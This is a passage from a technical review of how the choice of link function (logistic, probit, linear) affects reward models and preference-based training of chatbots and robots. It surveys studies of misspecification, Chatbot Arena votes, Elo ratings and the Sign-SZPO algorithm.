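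When the link is increasing, the multiple is positive, so the fitted reward ranks every option correctly. For least squares with normally distributed features, the multiple equals the average slope of the true link divided by c. Suppose choices are logistic with β = 1, Δ has a standard deviation of 2, and c is set to 1/4. The average slope is 0.151, so every weight converges to 61 per cent of its true value, and the ratios between weights are correct.

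Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, trace the least-squares case to earlier work by David Brillinger and bound the error when the third condition fails. It fails in both reversals, where each option has its own indicator feature. In the first example, comparisons with a gap of 0.45 always involve B and C, while those with a gap of 0.23 always involve D, so fitted differences can grow out of proportion to true ones. Features such as visit counts or the presence of a safety warning also take only a few values, so a developer cannot assume the condition holds.

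Li and Duan also show that some of the tests White found invalid become valid after a rescaling, provided the features have an elliptical distribution and the hypothesis does not depend on the units of reward. For example, a researcher could test whether politeness matters at all, or whether it matters as much as accuracy, without knowing the link.

### When the reward model is too simple

The guarantee for balanced comparisons assumes that the learner can give every option its own utility. A reward model instead computes scores from features, so it may contradict a unanimous preference even when the comparisons are balanced.

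Suppose every annotator prefers answer X to Y and Y to Z. The model's only feature is the number of examples in the answer, which is 10 for X, 0 for Y and 1 for Z. Most of the evidence comes from comparisons with X, which favour answers with more examples, so a logistic fit gives each example a weight of about 0.36. The model then predicts that annotators would choose Z over Y 59 per cent of the time, although none of them ever did.

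Changing the loss does not remove this risk. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports a theorem by Ge and co-authors that covers a broad class of convex losses, including the logistic and squared losses. For each loss in the class, some set of answers and annotators leads a linear reward model to reverse a preference that all the annotators share.

Direct preference optimisation has a similar weakness, because it represents rewards through the language model's own probabilities. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) assumes that people follow the Bradley–Terry model but that the language model cannot represent their rewards. Training then finds the closest rewards it can represent, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. The result therefore depends on those frequencies, and the trained model can reverse preferences or have a lower average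 reward than it had before training. The paper finds that average reward cannot fall in this way with a separate reward model and reinforcement learning.

### Why scale matters even if the order is right

A learner that only has to pick the best option from a list just needs rewards that put the options in the right order. When developers penalise a chatbot for moving away from its reference model, the size of the rewards also matters, because it determines how far the chatbot moves. The best policy is proportional to q₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ), where q₀(y) is the reference probability of response y, r(y) is its reward and τ is the strength of the penalty. When τ is small, small errors in r become large errors in the policy.

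If the wrong link multiplies every reward by the same factor, as under Li and Duan's conditions, multiplying τ by that factor cancels the error, and developers usually tune τ anyway. Uneven distortion is harder to correct. Suppose people's choices follow a linear link with c = 1/4, and there are two prompts, each with two possible answers. On the first prompt, the better answer wins 60 per cent of comparisons, which corresponds to a true reward gap of 0.4. On the second, it wins 99 per cent, a true gap of 1.96. A logistic fit gives gaps of 0.41 and 4.60.

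The table shows how often the best policy gives the better answer, if the reference model gives both equally often.

| Rewards used | 60% prompt | 99% prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True utilities, τ = 1 | 59.9% | 87.7% |
| Logistic fit, τ = 1 | 60.0% | 99.0% |
| Logistic fit, τ = 2.34 | 54.3% | 87.7% |

At τ = 1, the fitted rewards make the chatbot nearly certain on the second prompt. Raising τ corrects this but makes the chatbot too cautious on the first. No single value of τ gives the right policy on both.

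The same difficulty arises without any penalty when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a robot can finish a task slowly, which is worth 1, or attempt a shortcut that is worth 6 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. People compare each pair of outcomes equally often, and their choices follow a logistic link with β = 1. A linear fit ranks the outcomes correctly, but makes the step from slow completion to success only 2.7 times as large as the step from failure to slow completion, when the true ratio is 5. The robot should take the shortcut whenever its chance of success exceeds 17 per cent, but under the fitted utilities the threshold is 27 per cent. At a 25 per cent chance, the robot would choose the slow route and lose half a unit of utility on average.

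A logistic fit to linear choices tends to err the other way, by exaggerating the value of outcomes that nearly always win.

### Sensitivity to near-certain preferences

Even a small error in a win rate can matter if the win rate is near 0 or 1. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) studies how the prediction for one pair changes when the probabilities for two others change. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.99, B beats C with probability 0.02, and nobody compares A with C. The logistic link multiplies the odds, 99 × 2/98, so it predicts that A beats C 67 per cent of the time.

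Xu and Kankanhalli then shift the first probability by about one percentage point in each direction:

| A beats B | B beats C | Logistic prediction for A against C | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.02 | 0.995 | 0.520 |
| 0.9900 | 0.02 | 0.669 | 0.510 |
| 0.9801 | 0.02 | 0.501 | 0.500 |

(Their paper prints 0.96 for the first logistic prediction, but its own formula gives 0.995.) The rate of change is the slope of the link at the predicted gap divided by its slope at the observed gap. For the logistic link this is

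P(A beats C) P(C beats A) / [P(A beats B) P(B beats A)],

which equals 22 in the middle row. For the linear link it is always 1 within the valid range.

Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the rate has no upper limit for any smooth, strictly increasing link that approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them. This covers the probit link but not the linear one. Their formula for the logistic link implies that the rate exceeds 2 for about 7 per cent of all combinations of the two known probabilities, and exceeds 10 for about 0.3 per cent. Those shares assume that every combination is equally likely, and they would be larger in a dataset full of lopsided pairs.

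The linear link's steadiness is not evidence in its favour. If people really follow a logistic link, a win rate of 0.9999 reflects a much larger gap than 0.98, and the prediction for A against C should change. But a learner rarely knows such a rate accurately. If the true rate is 0.99, A would win all of 100 comparisons more than a third of the time.

Careless answers add a bias that more data cannot remove. Suppose the true link is logistic but 2 per cent of answers are random. A pair's win rate might then fall from 0.9999 to 0.99, and a logistic fit would give a utility gap of 4.6 instead of 9.2. The same carelessness reduces a gap of 1 by only about 2 per cent. A logistic fit to all the answers can therefore distort relative utilities even when the logistic curve is right for the attentive ones.

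To see whether trained chatbots show this sensitivity, Xu and Kankanhalli fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on invented preferences between dogs, cats and birds. In one set of runs, dogs beat cats in 99 per cent of their comparisons in the data. They varied how often cats beat birds from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5 points, and left out comparisons of dogs with birds. They trained with direct preference optimisation, using three random seeds per setting, and then asked each model for its preferences 200 times.

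The learned preferences sometimes jumped from near 0 to near 1 after a small change in the data, but not all the jumps occurred where the formula predicts them. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that the model's existing biases and optimisation difficulties may be responsible for the mismatch. The experiment shows that training can be unstable when some preferences are almost certain, but it only partly supports their explanation of the instability.

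They see a trade-off between modelling near-certain preferences faithfully and keeping other predictions stable. A developer could accept the instability in a narrow system that only has to suppress unsafe answers, and soften extreme preferences in a general-purpose system. In their analysis, asking people to rank three or more options also shrinks the sensitive region, but each answer takes more work.

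### Annotators who follow a different process

Dumoulin and colleagues use the term "annotator misspecification" for any mismatch between how annotators choose and how the model assumes they choose. They imagine that an annotator has an ideal distribution p* over outputs, which describes how often the annotator would like to see each one. The annotator prefers one output to another with a probability that is logistic in the difference of their scores, where

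score(y) = f(y) log p*(y) + g(y), with f(y) > 0.

If the model assumes the correct f and g, training on enough comparisons recovers p* exactly. A model that assumes the wrong f or g can match every choice and still produce the wrong distribution. The logistic curve is the same in both cases, so the error comes from how utility is defined.

Setting f = 1 and g = 0 gives the standard Bradley–Terry model with p* as each output's worth. This can favour short sentences, because a language model multiplies one probability per token and long sentences therefore tend to have much lower total probabilities. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used its probabilities to simulate an annotator. This annotator preferred short sentences to long ones 97 per cent of the time. Dividing the log-probability by the sentence's length reduced that to 5 per cent, a far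 more plausible rate for someone who likes long sentences.

A mismatch can also arise when every annotator follows the assumed rule but the model treats them as one person. In another simulation by Dumoulin and colleagues, an annotator who likes iced coffee gives 40 per cent of the answers, and one who likes hot coffee gives the other 60 per cent. A generative model trained on their combined choices generates lukewarm coffee, which neither wants.

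In a simplified version, temperatures run from −10 to 10, the two favourites are iced coffee at −2.5 and hot coffee at 2.5, and each annotator always chooses the cup closer to their favourite. Against cups drawn evenly from the whole scale, the hot coffee wins 80 per cent of the time, lukewarm coffee at 0 wins 75 per cent and the iced coffee wins 70 per cent. Lukewarm coffee does well because both annotators prefer it to the extremes. A logistic fit to these balanced comparisons therefore ranks it above the iced coffee that one annotator likes best.

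The same thing happened with text. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated one annotator who liked sentences of up to 20 tokens and another who liked sentences of 30 to 50. They collected 32,768 comparisons, choosing an annotator at random for each, and trained a language model on them. This model produced medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator's own model did. When the comparisons came from a single simulated annotator who liked both short and long sentences, the trained model correctly produced both.

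Dumoulin and colleagues treated the annotator's identity as a hidden variable, which let them separate the coffee drinkers without knowing who gave each answer, but the same approach failed on the sentences.

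## Which link do human choices follow?

The evidence does not yet show which link human choices follow. Logistic and probit models usually fit real data about equally well. Both fail statistical tests on large collections of chatbot votes, but the shape of the curve may not be the reason. Studies of human data mostly compare the logistic link with the probit, or one definition of utility with another, and leave out the linear link.

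### Which observations could decide?

The most direct test is to plot how often people choose an option against a measure of the utility difference Δ that does not come from their choices, such as money or physical length. The measure has to be on the right scale. If each extra dollar matters less to someone than the last, a plot of their choices against dollars will be curved even if their link is linear.

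The three-option test avoids this problem because it uses only choices. Suppose A beats B with probability 1/2 + d, and B beats C equally often. The linear link then predicts that A beats C with probability 1/2 + 2d, and the logistic link predicts 1/2 + 2d/(1 + 4d²). The predictions differ by

8d³/(1 + 4d²).

With d = 0.2, the linear prediction is 0.900 and the logistic prediction is 0.845. The earlier estimate that 120 to 170 judgements could separate them treated the two rates of 0.7 as known. In an experiment those rates are also estimates, and their errors add to the error in the prediction. If people follow the logistic link and give n judgements on each pair, the linear prediction is off by 0.055 on average, and the variance of this error is (0.21 + 0.21 + 0.13)/n. The average error equals two standard errors at about 720 judgements per pair, or 2,200 across the three pairs.

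If people follow the linear link instead, about 330 judgements per pair are enough to reject the logistic one. Fewer are needed because the logistic curve is flatter at the predicted gap, so only 62 per cent of any error in the first two rates carries over to the prediction. An experimenter should plan for roughly twice these numbers, since a true difference of two standard errors gives only about an even chance of a significant result.

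Close pairs are little help in telling the two links apart, because the difference between their predictions shrinks with the cube of d, the gap between the options. Halving d multiplies the number of judgements needed by about 64.

| A beats B, and B beats C | Logistic prediction for A against C | Linear prediction | Judgements per pair to reject the linear link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.599 | 0.600 | 3,000,000 |
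| 0.60 | 0.692 | 0.700 | 47,000 |
| 0.65 | 0.775 | 0.800 | 4,100 |
| 0.70 | 0.845 | 0.900 | 720 |
| 0.75 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 190 |

Careless answers to very lopsided pairs can also look like a logistic curve. If A beats B 80 per cent of the time and B beats C 80 per cent of the time, the logistic link predicts that A beats C 94.1 per cent of the time. A judge with a clipped linear link who answers at random 12 per cent of the time can produce the same three rates. The experimenter could tell these judges apart by adding pairs with an even larger gap, because the careless judge would still be wrong 6 per cent of the time, while the logistic judge would make fewer errors as the gap grew.

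A researcher can also fit both links to part of the data and see which better predicts the rest. The usual score is the log loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. The choice of link often has only a small effect on this score. Suppose people follow a linear link with rates of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9. The best logistic fit to equal numbers of each comparison predicts 0.725, 0.725 and 0.875, and its log loss is worse by only 0.002. That difference would reach two standard errors only with about 3,700 held-out judgements. However, a clipped linear link can give a choice a probability of 0, so one mistaken key press can make its log loss infinite. A fair comparison therefore has to allow for random answers under both links.

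### Choices plotted against a measured gap

Xing reanalyses an experiment that comes close to the direct test. Tavares, Perona and Rangel, who published the data in 2017, showed 25 participants pairs of tilted bars and asked which was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the gap between the bars at up to three steps in either direction, so Xing did not have to infer its size from the answers. Across 31,854 trials, the pooled choices followed a logistic curve with a slope of β = 1.14 per step. On that curve, participants answer correctly 76, 91 and 97 per cent of the time for gaps of one, two and three steps.

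No single straight line passes through those three points, because a line that reaches 76 per cent at one step reaches 100 per cent at two. But pooling people with different slopes can produce a curve from straight lines. When Xing fitted each participant separately, the slopes ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. Three equal groups of judges who followed clipped linear links with slopes of 0.41, 0.23 and 0.135 would together answer correctly 76, 91 and 97 per cent of the time, the same as the logistic curve.

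The pooled curve therefore cannot rule out judges who follow a linear link, but the individual curves might, since participants averaged about 1,270 trials each. Xing reports only logistic fits. Even a clear result for one participant would depend on whether equal steps in angle look equally large, and people may judge angles differently from how they judge which robot or answer is better.

### Why the logistic and probit links are so hard to separate

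Statisticians have compared the logistic and probit links for decades. Hal Stern's 1992 paper is titled "Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?" "Linear" here has David's older meaning and does not refer to the straight-line link. Hamilton and colleagues cite Stern and a 1967 paper by Chambers and Cox for the conclusion that fitted logistic and probit models are usually very similar in practice.

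An earlier paper by Stern, *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models*, helps to explain why. It connects the two links through a family of models in which two players compete to be the first to score r points. Each player scores at random moments, at a steady average rate, so the time needed to score r points has a gamma distribution. With r = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model, and as r grows it approaches the probit model.

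The value of r makes little difference in the three-option test. If A beats B 70 per cent of the time and B beats C equally often, A should beat C with probability 0.845 for r = 1, 0.849 for r = 2 and 0.853 in the probit limit. Allowing for error in all three rates, separating r = 1 from the probit limit would take nearly 20,000 judgements per pair, so both would fit the data from an experiment of ordinary size equally well.

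The linear link's prediction of 0.900 is much further away. The linear link is also outside the gamma family, because the models in that family give each option its own independent error, and independent errors cannot produce a straight line. So the similarity between logistic and probit fits is no reason to expect a linear link to fit equally well, unless the data consist mostly of close pairs.

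### Why good calibration is weak evidence

A reward model is calibrated if answers it gives an 80 per cent chance of winning do win 80 per cent of the time. In a 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, Bai and co-authors at Anthropic plotted how often people preferred the higher-scored answer against the difference in the reward model's scores. For a model trained only on judgements of helpfulness, the results followed the logistic curve closely. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident.

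A calibration plot that matches the logistic curve does not confirm the logistic link, because training with the logistic loss fits the score gaps on the horizontal axis so that the curve reproduces the choice rates. Suppose people follow a linear link with c = 1/4. A true gap of 1 produces a win rate of 75 per cent, which the reward model fits with a gap of 1.10. A true gap of 1.8 produces a win rate of 95 per cent, which it fits with a gap of 2.94. Both win rates lie exactly on the logistic curve when plotted against the fitted gaps. A model trained with a linear link could look just as well calibrated on a straight line.

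The scores have this freedom when each prompt has only two answers, because no third comparison constrains them. A network that shares its weights across prompts has somewhat less freedom, so good calibration is some evidence that the scores and the link work well together, but it does not show which of them is responsible. Poor calibration is ambiguous too, since a network that has memorised its training data will be overconfident even if people follow the logistic link perfectly.

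Calibration is more informative when prompts have at least three answers. A developer could then apply the three-option test by training on comparisons of A with B and B with C and checking the predictions for A against C.

### A wrong Δ can look like a wrong link

People may also judge trajectories by something other than the sum of rewards. If so, plotting their choices against the difference in return would give a misleading curve, whichever link their choices follow.

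*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two clips of a fast-moving car. In one, the car heads straight for a brick wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher return because nothing bad has happened yet, so any increasing link with F(0) = 1/2 predicts that most people will prefer it. If most people prefer the second clip, the error must be in Δ.

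Regret handles this case better. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

value of the first state − (return + value of the last state),

where the value of a state is the most reward the agent could still earn from there. The first car has thrown away most of the value it started with, so its regret is high.

Knox and colleagues tested the two definitions on a delivery game. A van moved around a 10-by-10 grid, gaining $50 for reaching its destination and losing $50 for hitting a sheep, with small costs and gains for road surfaces, roadblocks and coins. Participants learned the rules by playing, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips, most of them three moves long. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which return and regret disagreed. They collected data from 143 people and removed those who did poorly on a comprehension test or ever preferred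 hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

Both models used the logistic curve, with one scaling factor fitted to the data. In ten-fold cross-validation, the results were:

| Model | Log loss on held-out answers |
|---|---|
| Always predict 50 per cent | 0.69 |
| Difference in return | 0.62 |
| Difference in regret | 0.57 |

The gap between return and regret is 0.05, more than twenty times the 0.002 gap between the links in the three-option example. A developer who wants a more accurate model of human choices may therefore gain more from a better definition of Δ than from a better link.

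One of the study's findings does not depend on the link. Among pairs whose returns differed by the same amount, people tended to favour the clip that ended in a better position relative to its start. The rank correlation was at least 0.3 for the two return differences with enough data. Because pairs with the same Δ must have the same choice rate under any link, Δ could not consist only of the difference in return.

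A learner also needs to know less about the link if preferences follow regret. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of every pair of clips identify the best policies if the clip with lower regret wins more than half the time and clips with equal regret split evenly. Optimal clips are exactly those with zero regret, so the top-ranked clips show which actions are best. Within those conditions, the judge's error rate does not matter and can be zero. If preferences follow summed reward instead, comparisons from a judge who never errs may not identify the best policy.

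The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions. To make that difficult, the researchers designed a game in which the best route was hard to find from most squares, and regret still predicted choices better. The result comes from one small game whose players had learned the rewards in advance, so it may not apply to chatbot answers.

### Attention that varies from pair to pair

Even with the right Δ and a logistic link for every pair, one curve may not describe all the choices. Xing models the log-odds of choosing the first option as

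η + βΔ,

where both η and β can differ between pairs. The multiplier β measures how much attention reaches the relevant difference. The default η covers influences that would remain without any attention to quality, such as the order of the answers or an attractive format. The equation borrows its form from the theory of rational inattention described earlier.

A vote close to 50–50 can mean either that the answers are nearly equal or that one has a serious flaw that few voters notice. The second case worries Xing more, because the most important mistakes of a capable AI system may be the hardest to see. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward. More votes of the same kind cannot separate them, because each vote provides information only about the total η + βΔ.

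Inattentive voters must cast more votes to identify the better answer, even when β is known. Xing derives a minimum number of votes for deciding which of two answers is better. If the gap is 1 and the error rate must stay below 5 per cent, the minimum is 4 votes for β = 1 and 325 for β = 0.1. This minimum grows with 1/β², so making voters twice as attentive cuts the number of votes needed to about a quarter.

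Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With the example's scale parameter set to 0.4, voters choose as follows:

| Pair | True gap | β | Better answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B against C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% |

The better answer wins most of the votes in every pair, yet a logistic fit to equal numbers of votes from each pair gives A a reward of 0.98 and B a reward of 1.11, with C at zero. C's flaws are obvious beside B but hard to notice beside A, so B wins 64 per cent of its votes averaged over both opponents, while A wins 60 per cent.

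Some distortions cannot be detected from the votes. If every voter likes bullet points, and an answer's bonus for them is the same against every opponent, the Bradley–Terry model can fit perfectly, with each score equal to the answer's quality plus its formatting bonus. Passing the cycle test therefore shows that one set of scores can explain the choices, but not that the scores measure what the developer cares about.

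The experiment with tilted bars gives some support to both parts of the model. Slopes varied sixfold between people, which shows that the same gap can affect people very differently, though the variation may reflect eyesight as well as attention. At a given gap, looking at one bar for an extra second was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as one step of real difference. It is unclear whether looking longer influenced the choice, since people may look longer at what they are about to choose.

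Response times also carried more information about the size of the gap than single choices did. Average times fell from 2.2 seconds for equal bars to 1.4 seconds for the largest gap. Xing estimated that one response time carried 0.035 bits of this information, and one choice only 0.0001 bits.

### What chatbot votes show

The largest set of human comparisons in these tests comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two chatbots. Xing started with 57,477 votes on 64 language models, excluded ties, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

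The analysis splits the observed log-odds into the part that a set of scores can reproduce and a cyclic remainder. The remainder made up 4.2 per cent of the total weighted sum of squares. Chance alone produces some remainder, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets in which the Bradley–Terry model was true. The remainder averaged 2.5 per cent in these datasets and reached 4.2 per cent in only 0.8 per cent of them.

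The departure is statistically clear but small. The best Bradley–Terry fit loses 0.0034 bits per vote compared with the observed rates, or about 0.0013 bits after a correction for noise. In the earlier three-option example, fitting a logistic link to linear choices lost 0.003 bits. However, the evidence weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

A wrong link, uneven attention or a mixture of voters with different tastes would each produce a cyclic remainder. The direction of the departure could help to tell them apart. If choices are linear, with probabilities of 0.7 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C and 0.9 for A over C, the log-odds for A over C exceed the sum of the other two by 0.50. In the earlier mixture of logistic voters, half of whom were indifferent, they fall short by 0.55. The reported share is calculated from squares, so it doesn't show the direction,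 and in a dataset with both linear choices and a mixture of voters, the two departures could largely cancel. Xing found the largest excess on coding prompts, where careful evaluation is hardest, but that comparison was not statistically significant on its own.

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, test whether a chosen link fits the data. Their test fits utilities to half the votes and measures the squared distance between the predicted and observed rates in the other half. The threshold is the distance that only 5 per cent of simulated datasets exceed when the link is correct. They ran the test on many random splits of Arena votes. For small groups of language models, about 10 per cent of the splits exceeded the threshold under either a logistic or a probit link. For the 21 models that appeared most often, about 60 per cent did. A group of about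 nine models still fitted well.

Since both links failed on the larger groups, replacing one with the other would not repair the fit. The failure may have a cause other than the shape of the curve. Makur and Singh separated votes by whether a model's answer was shown first or second, so a preference for the first answer would make every link fit worse. Larger groups also make a given misfit easier to detect. When every pair has k comparisons, the smallest detectable error per pair shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), where n is the number of options. With equal votes per pair, a test on 21 models could detect errors about half as large as those a test on five could detect.

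Their experiments cover the logistic and probit links. The conditions they place on the curve's shape also hold for a linear link that never reaches its cut-off, so the same statistic could test that link on these votes.

### Elo predicts well even when the model is wrong

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) found in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that the Bradley–Terry model can fail these tests without predicting badly. They studied Elo ratings on eight datasets, including chess, tennis, Go and Chatbot Arena. Elo uses the logistic link to predict each result, then adjusts both ratings in proportion to the difference between the result and the prediction. A player with a predicted 0.6 chance of winning gains 0.4 times a step size after a win and drops by 0.6 times the same step size after a loss.

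They report that a statistical test rejected the Bradley–Terry model on all eight datasets. The test estimates player strengths from half the games, then checks whether adding both players' estimated strengths as extra terms improves a new fit to the other half. The result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the new fit already includes a free strength parameter for every player. The difference between the extra terms therefore adds nothing, and only their sum could improve the fit. Because the researchers reversed the order of the players at random, the effect of that sum should average to zero even if the model is wrong. Some of the very large test statistics may therefore reflect fits that had not fully converged. On Chatbot Arena, this version of the test did not reject the model, but a version with different terms did (p = 0.001), consistent with the other Arena results.

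Their comparison of predictions does not depend on that test. They compared Elo with Glicko and TrueSkill, two similar systems that also track uncertainty about each player, and with two more flexible systems that can represent cycles. Elo, Glicko or TrueSkill had the lowest log loss on seven of the eight datasets.

Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting a rating system's total loss into the loss of the best fixed set of ratings, which is higher when the model is wrong, and the extra loss from having to learn those ratings. For Elo, the extra loss per game is at most proportional to √(N/T) for N players and T games, even if the model is wrong and players' skills change. A system that estimates a separate win rate for every pair has far more values to estimate. In simulations where the Bradley–Terry model was false, Elo did well when each player had few games, but the flexible systems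 did better than Elo when data were plentiful.

A good prediction score is weak evidence for the logistic link. TrueSkill, which uses a normal curve, had a lower loss than Glicko, which uses a logistic one, on five of the eight datasets. The systems also update their ratings differently, so we can learn little about the curves from this narrow lead.

On the Arena votes, the five systems had losses between 0.660 and 0.662. A perfect forecaster would match Elo's loss of 0.661 if every favourite won about 63 per cent of the time. At that win rate, the predictions of linear and logistic links with the same slope at zero differ by only about 0.3 percentage points. Some pairs may be more lopsided than the average, but the two links probably make nearly the same predictions for most of these votes.

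### Has anyone tested the linear link on human choices between trajectories?

Christiano and colleagues trained robots on human choices between clips, and Knox and colleagues predicted human choices between routes. Both studies assumed a logistic link. Novoseller and colleagues assumed a linear link but used simulated users. None of these three studies tested a linear link on human choices between trajectories.

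An experimenter could run such a test with clips like those in the delivery game. If two clips start in the same state and end in the same state, the values of those states cancel, and the clips differ in regret by the same amount as in return. The experimenter could therefore vary this difference without first establishing whether people care about regret or return. The three-option test could use three groups of such clips, spaced so that people choose the better clip about 70 per cent of the time when comparing clips from neighbouring groups.

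The experimenter would need to analyze each person's answers separately, because pooling can make linear judges look logistic. One person would take about two to three hours to give 2,200 answers, at the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues reported. The experimenter would also need many different clips for each gap, since someone who saw the same pair hundreds of times would start to remember their earlier answer.

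## Can a learner avoid choosing a link?

A learner can avoid choosing a link if it only has to find the better of two options, or if it has enough data to estimate the link along with the utilities. The first approach does not measure how strong the preferences are, and the second usually needs more data or a more complicated training procedure.

### Four ideas from econometrics

Economists studied unknown links long before anyone trained chatbots on comparisons. Kallus draws on four of their methods, which all estimate the weights of known features.

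Charles Manski's maximum score method, published in 1975, picks the weights that correctly predict the winner of as many comparisons as possible. It assumes only that the better option wins more than half the time, so the noise can differ from pair to pair. The method uses only the sign of each predicted difference. Its error falls with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times as much for a logistic fit with the correct link.

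Aaron Han's rank correlation method of 1987 also uses the size of the gaps. If A beats B 80 per cent of the time and C beats D 60 per cent of the time, A's lead over B must be larger than C's lead over D under any increasing link. Han looks for weights that give larger predicted differences to the comparisons that the first option wins. With this method, halving the error takes the usual four times as many comparisons, but the method works only if every pair shares the same link.

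In 1983 Stephen Cosslett estimated the link along with the weights. For each candidate set of weights, his method finds the increasing curve that best fits the choices, then keeps the weights whose curve has the highest likelihood. In 1993 Roger Klein and Richard Spady used a smooth estimate of the curve and reached the best precision possible in large samples when the link is unknown.

### Improving a policy by majority vote

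Zhang and Ying built a reinforcement learning algorithm, Sign-SZPO, that relies on the same information as Manski's method, namely which side wins more often. It never estimates a reward. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw a random vector v and add μv to the policy's d parameters, where μ is a small distance.
2. Run the current policy and the perturbed one to collect N pairs of batches, with D trajectories in each batch.
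3. Ask a judge which batch in each pair has the higher average return.
4. If the perturbed policy wins most of the votes, move the parameters along v. If it loses, move them in the opposite direction.

Let g be the gradient of the average return, which points in the direction of fastest improvement. For small μ, the perturbation changes the average return by about μ(g·v), so the vote shows which of v and −v points uphill. Averaged over random vectors, and assuming the vote is right, the step before scaling by the learning rate is

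E[sign(g·v) v] = √(2/π) × g/|g|.

This average step is about 0.80 long and points exactly along the gradient. Individual steps are far less efficient. The robot policies in Zhang and Ying's experiments had about 6,000 parameters, so v had a typical length of 77, and on average only about 1 per cent of that length was movement along the gradient. The average step also stays the same length however small the gradient becomes, so the learning rate has to shrink over time.

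The only property of the link that matters is that F(Δ) exceeds 1/2 exactly when Δ is positive. If each judge picks the better of two trajectories 55 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 independent judges picks it 84 per cent of the time, whether the link is linear or logistic.

### What the guarantee requires

The proof assumes a strictly increasing, symmetric link with a positive slope at zero and no sudden changes in slope. The logistic link meets these conditions, as does a linear link that never reaches its cut-off. A clipped linear link does not, because its slope changes suddenly at each cut-off and is zero beyond it. The proof also assumes that the average return changes smoothly with the policy's parameters.

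Under these conditions, after T updates the expected size of the gradient is at most of the order of

√d × [√(H/T) + 1/(√F′(0) × N^(1/4)) + √ε],

up to constants and logarithms, where returns lie between 0 and H. A small gradient means that no small change to the policy would help much, though a very different policy might still be better.

The last term, ε, is needed because when outcomes are random, votes on single trajectories can favour the policy with the lower average return, as with the risky and safe policies described earlier. Zhang and Ying define ε as the gap in average return above which the votes reliably favour the better policy. Larger batches reduce ε, which falls roughly as H/√D. Under a link that is linear over the whole range of returns, ε is zero even for single trajectories.

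For other links, the guarantee is useful only with enormous batches. With returns between 0 and 10 and a logistic link with β = 1, Zhang and Ying's formula limits ε to 8.3 for batches of 100 trajectories and to 1.2 for batches of 10,000. No person could compare the average quality of two batches of 10,000 robot runs. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may be unable to judge large batches.

Under this rate, halving all three terms requires 4 times as many updates, 16 times as many comparisons per update and 16 times as many trajectories per batch, for a total of 64 times as many judgements and 1,024 times as many trajectories. A linear link removes the need for larger batches, but its slope can be at most 1/(2H) without clipping. For H = 50 the maximum slope is 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a logistic link with β = 1. At that maximum, the second term is five times larger, and offsetting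 the increase would take 625 times as many comparisons per update.

The perturbation size μ has to balance two errors. If μ is too large, the gradient no longer predicts the change in return. If it is too small, the two policies are so similar that the votes between them are nearly random.

### Does a wrong link hurt robot training?

Zhang and Ying tested Sign-SZPO on two simulated robots, the two-legged runner HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. They mainly compared it with ZPG, an earlier algorithm of theirs that perturbs the policy in the same way but converts the share of votes into a difference in return, assuming a logistic link throughout. The other comparisons were with online DPO, standard reinforcement learning with a reward model, and an evolution strategy that keeps whichever policy wins the vote.

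Every method started from a policy trained to imitate an expert and updated it 1,000 times. For each update, the direct methods had 101 simulated judges compare one pair of trajectories. The table gives the final policy's average return over 50 runs, with confidence intervals.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic judges | HalfCheetah, linear judges | Hopper, logistic judges | Hopper, linear judges |
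|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1588.9 ± 95.9 | 1541.7 ± 107.4 | 3054.7 ± 90.0 | 3006.1 ± 93.8 |
| ZPG | 1733.5 ± 72.9 | 1345.6 ± 44.1 | 3078.8 ± 86.1 | 2830.8 ± 100.6 |
| Online DPO | 536.8 ± 45.4 | 305.1 ± 51.3 | 1249.8 ± 45.5 | 1213.3 ± 35.2 |
| Evolution strategy | 168.8 ± 36.1 | 224.2 ± 40.4 | 1857.7 ± 131.3 | 1443.2 ± 115.3 |
| Reward model | 8.7 ± 78.4 | −37.0 ± 57.0 | 194.7 ± 27.0 | 195.0 ± 26.1 |

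On HalfCheetah, ZPG's return fell by 22 per cent when the judges changed from logistic to linear, while Sign-SZPO's fell by only 3 per cent. ZPG outperformed Sign-SZPO when its assumed link was correct, but fell behind it when the link was wrong. Zhang and Ying attribute ZPG's worse results to the mismatch. Its updates still tend to point in the right direction, but their size is wrong, as if the learning rate were changing at random.

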